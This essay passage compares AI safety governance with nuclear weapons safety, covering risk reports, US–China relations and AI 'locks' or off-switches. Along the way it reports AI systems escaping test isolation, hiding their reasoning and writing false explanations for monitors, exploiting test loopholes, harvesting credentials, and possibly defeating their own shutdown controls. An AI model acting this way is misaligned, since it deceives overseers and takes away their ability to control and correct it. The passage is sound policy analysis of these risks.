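Nobody can yet cite decades of experience as evidence that AI is safe. ChatGPT was released about four years ago, and four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above about 53 per cent, by the same arithmetic that applies to accidental detonations. For a model that has been in use for six months, the same calculation rules out only yearly risks above 99 per cent. These limits also assume that the risk stays constant, but each new model is more capable than the last.

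AI developers can count test runs instead of years, and unlike nuclear powers they can easily collect millions of cases. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. The search flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude and found no other case as serious as the four. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million.

Like the early American limits on accidental detonation, that figure is ambiguous because it depends on what one counts. Probably very few of the 481 million transcripts involved a model with hacking tools, no safeguards and an open connection. In the British tests, where all three were present, Mythos 5 misbehaved in one run in five. The search also looked first for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed other kinds of misbehaviour.

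Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes limited use of a clean record. The company judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe and pervasive misalignment it had not noticed. Of the four claims supporting this judgment, one rests on experience with earlier Anthropic models. The others concern training that staff had designed adversarially, the training actually used, and direct assessment of the models.

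Like the safeguards on a bomb, these arguments add up only if they can fail independently. Suppose a sceptic starts by putting the chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims at one in five, and a model without such aims is three times as likely to pass the check behind each argument. Passing four independent checks would reduce the chance to about 0.3 per cent. If a model skilled at concealment could pass all four, they would give little more evidence than one, and the chance would still be about 8 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges part of this difficulty by listing as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

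METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. If the reviewers are right, the record is little evidence about the next, more capable model. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, also accepted that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

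Governments have relied less on a clean safety record than the nuclear cases would suggest. In September a new version of China's AI safety framework warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might exceed human control. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Most of the publicised escapes involved American models, so Chinese readers may have read the warning as partly about a rival.

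Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, doubted that his country's quiet record showed anything good. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that worried Americans. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he concluded Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". His reasoning about the record was sound, but speeding up would increase the danger.

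### Employees, executives and presidents

More than two dozen people told Axios, an American news site, about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several complained that executives did not understand how serious the risks had become.

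This looks like the old division between the Joint Chiefs and Sandia. But worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and two dozen sources cannot show what thousands of employees think. The executives have also warned in public, which no American commander did in 1958. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace. Anthropic also mentioned existential dangers in its share prospectus.

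The difference may lie in whether a warning hurts the person who gives it. A general who admitted that his bombs were dangerous risked losing permission to keep them on alert. An AI executive who calls a model dangerous may also make it sound impressive, and Li Yang suggested that large companies favour safety rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. A warning from someone who gains by giving it is weak evidence, like a commander's assurance that his weapons are safe. Actions that set a company back are better evidence. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a model to allow more work on security, and OpenAI paused training, although Li noted that OpenAI did so only after reports of troubling behaviour.

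The gap is wider between the laboratories and the White House. On 14 September President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report from the same day in which he said a smart president was all it took to rein AI in. Trump spoke after months of published incidents, so secrecy cannot explain his confidence as it did Eisenhower's. By November he had softened and accepted that some guardrails were needed.

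In China, President Xi Jinping has said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the developer DeepSeek, co-authored a paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". The ruling party values order, so it has reasons to talk about control besides concern about AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese engineers are privately more worried than their leaders.

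### Judging a rival by its government

Surveys show what citizens believe more clearly than speeches do, though they do not show what governments believe. The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, report that a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country and 32 per cent did not. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* gives the corresponding figures for others:

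| Body to regulate AI | Median share who trust it | Median share who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents' own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

People thus tended to trust their own country more than either of the two leading AI powers. But Pew asked about regulation, and someone who trusts a government to punish AI fraud may have no view on whether it could stop a runaway system.

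American opinion departs from the pattern. Only 44 per cent of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI, while 47 per cent did not, and almost as many (43 per cent) trusted the European Union. Much of the division was partisan, with 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusting their country, against 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Supporters of the governing party were also more trusting in most other countries. Americans still trusted their rival China far less, with 13 per cent trusting it and 76 per cent not.

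That judgement follows how much people like a country more closely than what the country has done to regulate AI. On paper, China had done more than the United States. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, which Americans were still debating. Yet in Turkey, 55 per cent of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, against 21 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. The gap was wider for the United States, at 57 per cent against 12.

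These figures give the prediction only partial support. People can like a country without approving of its type of government, and more people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. A respondent may also reasonably doubt that a government that censors its critics will use AI rules to protect the public. Pew did not survey China, so it has no matching figures for Chinese views of the United States.

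Chinese officials seem to judge American AI more by its purposes than by its safeguards. Thorbecke reports that Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Evidence of American practice did not remove this distrust. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had nonetheless been preparing for some of the same risks.

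### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed only on simple measures. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper published by Sandia, calls this the most significant advance in the two countries' talks on AI. Trump and Xi set up a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026. After they met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, they would keep AI "always under human control".

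Like Article 1 of the 1971 agreement on accidents, these commitments let each government say that humans should stay in control without admitting that its own systems might escape that control. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its commitments. The incident channel also works only if the other side answers, and Beijing declined a call from the Pentagon during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese spy balloon.

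Advice to the American government has mostly favoured modest steps. RAND suggested discussing risk management and incident reporting, because technical help could also improve China's models. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed using the September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share some research. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his modest approach "AI safety in parallel".

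So far this fits the prediction, but neither government is known to have asked for or refused a safety method built into the other's best models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is evidence against the prediction. It trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, which changes the model itself, so it is about as deeply integrated as a safety method can be. American researchers published it years ago, and developers in both countries use it. Unlike stronglinks, such methods spread through research papers before governments thought of withholding them.

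China shows signs of fearing back doors in American AI. Chinese authorities regard closed American models such as Mythos as a national security risk, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Chinese developers prefer open-weight models, whose files anybody can download and run, partly because security teams can inspect and change them. A government worried about back doors would be unlikely to accept an American safety device that it couldn't inspect.

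### Where the analogy fails

Scholars often compare AI with nuclear weapons, and critics often object that AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly in private hands and hard to detect. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear record. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The differences also affect how much weight each prediction deserves.

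In the nuclear cases, governments were judging weapons they owned, but private companies build the leading American AI models. Washington has less reason to defend a company's record, and the Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. This weakens the prediction that a country will see its own near misses as harmless. Competition may also shift the mutual suspicion from countries to firms, as Altman's remark about Anthropic suggests.

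Companies have also given outsiders limited inside access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the month it happened, and Anthropic's January incident became public after about eight months. The false alarms of October 1962, by contrast, stayed secret for many years. Faster disclosure makes it harder for leaders to be confident out of ignorance, but it also gives rivals more to criticise. American companies have disclosed most of the known incidents, so American AI may look less safe than Chinese AI merely because its record is more open. A similar difference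 in openness weakened Gusterson's comparison of the American and Pakistani arsenals. Developers that expect candour to count against them may disclose less.

Outsiders can download and test many Chinese models, which they could never do with a rival's warhead. Frontier Security, an American organisation, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its test environment. Such tests weaken the prediction that people will judge a rival's AI by its government, at least for Americans judging Chinese AI. Chinese researchers cannot examine Claude or GPT in the same way, so they rely more on suspicion. Testing a published model also reveals little about how its developer controls unreleased ones. Publishing a model creates a danger too, because anyone can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it.

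AI does not have a long accident-free record, so governments should be less able to argue that it is safe because no catastrophe has happened. But they may not be less confident. The Joint Chiefs trusted sealed-pit weapons before those weapons had much of a record, because they counted the safety mechanisms. AI developers can count mechanisms too, and if several years pass without a catastrophe, governments may again treat a clean record as evidence of safety.

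The most important difference from nuclear weapons is that an AI system may act to defeat its safeguards. Sandia could burn and crush a switch and expect others of the same type to fail in the same way, because a switch doesn't change its behavior when engineers are watching. Mills's sources described internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If those sources are right, a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for bombs. In Anthropic's *Risk Report*, Claude reviews the risk assessment of its own model family.

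A hazard of this kind strengthens the prediction that the people closest to the systems will worry most, since they see the strange behaviour first. It also gives rivals more reason to help each other, because a loss of control in one country could be disastrous for the other. Rendall and colleagues describe the usual dangers of an arms race, being overtaken and provoking a war, and add a new one, that humanity might lose control altogether.

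### A permissive action link for AI

Several writers have suggested borrowing the idea of the coded lock for AI. Ding's study of nuclear assistance considers the prospects for "Permissive Action Links for AI". In its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes a related measure, a mandatory off-switch for all advanced AI systems.

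A lock would keep unauthorized people from using a model or its most dangerous abilities, as a PAL does with a warhead, so a government worried about theft needs one. If the worry is loss of control, the government needs an off-switch that lets people stop a system already acting against their wishes. The switch is harder to build because the system might interfere with it.

An AI lock would be as easy to share as the early PAL only if its protection lay in a secret key, so that explaining the design did not help anyone open an American lock. Engineers would also have to be able to describe it without revealing how their models work. The recipient would have to be able to build and inspect its own version, because a Chinese laboratory offered a finished American device would fear a kill switch, as Pakistan did.

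A lock on an AI model would also have to be hard to remove. A PAL sits inside a physical weapon, which nobody can duplicate by copying a file. Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run the model on other machines without a software lock. Building the lock into the computer chips would help, but American firms design many of the best chips, so Chinese buyers would have even more reason to suspect a back door.

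The lock would also have to withstand the system it controls. Unlike a warhead, an AI agent could search for the code that unlocks it. OpenAI's agents found credentials on government websites, and Anthropic's models got past weak passwords. A secret key would protect little if an agent could find it on the network or persuade an employee to hand it over.

Even a lock that met all these conditions might do harm if it encouraged wider use. RAND compares such help to giving a driver better seatbelts and brakes, which may lead the driver to go faster. This effect was limited for PALs, because the probability that Moscow would disperse its warheads could not exceed one, but the use of AI has no such limit. If a safety method made each use ten times less likely to go wrong but led China to use AI in twenty times as many military systems, the total risk would double.

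None of the devices now under discussion clearly meets these conditions. Safety practices come closer, because a developer can describe them without revealing how its models work. In its public account of its incidents, Anthropic explains that its test machines were connected when everybody thought they were isolated, and describes how it searched its records for signs of internet access. A Chinese developer could run a similar search on its own transcripts without any American hardware, code or permission.
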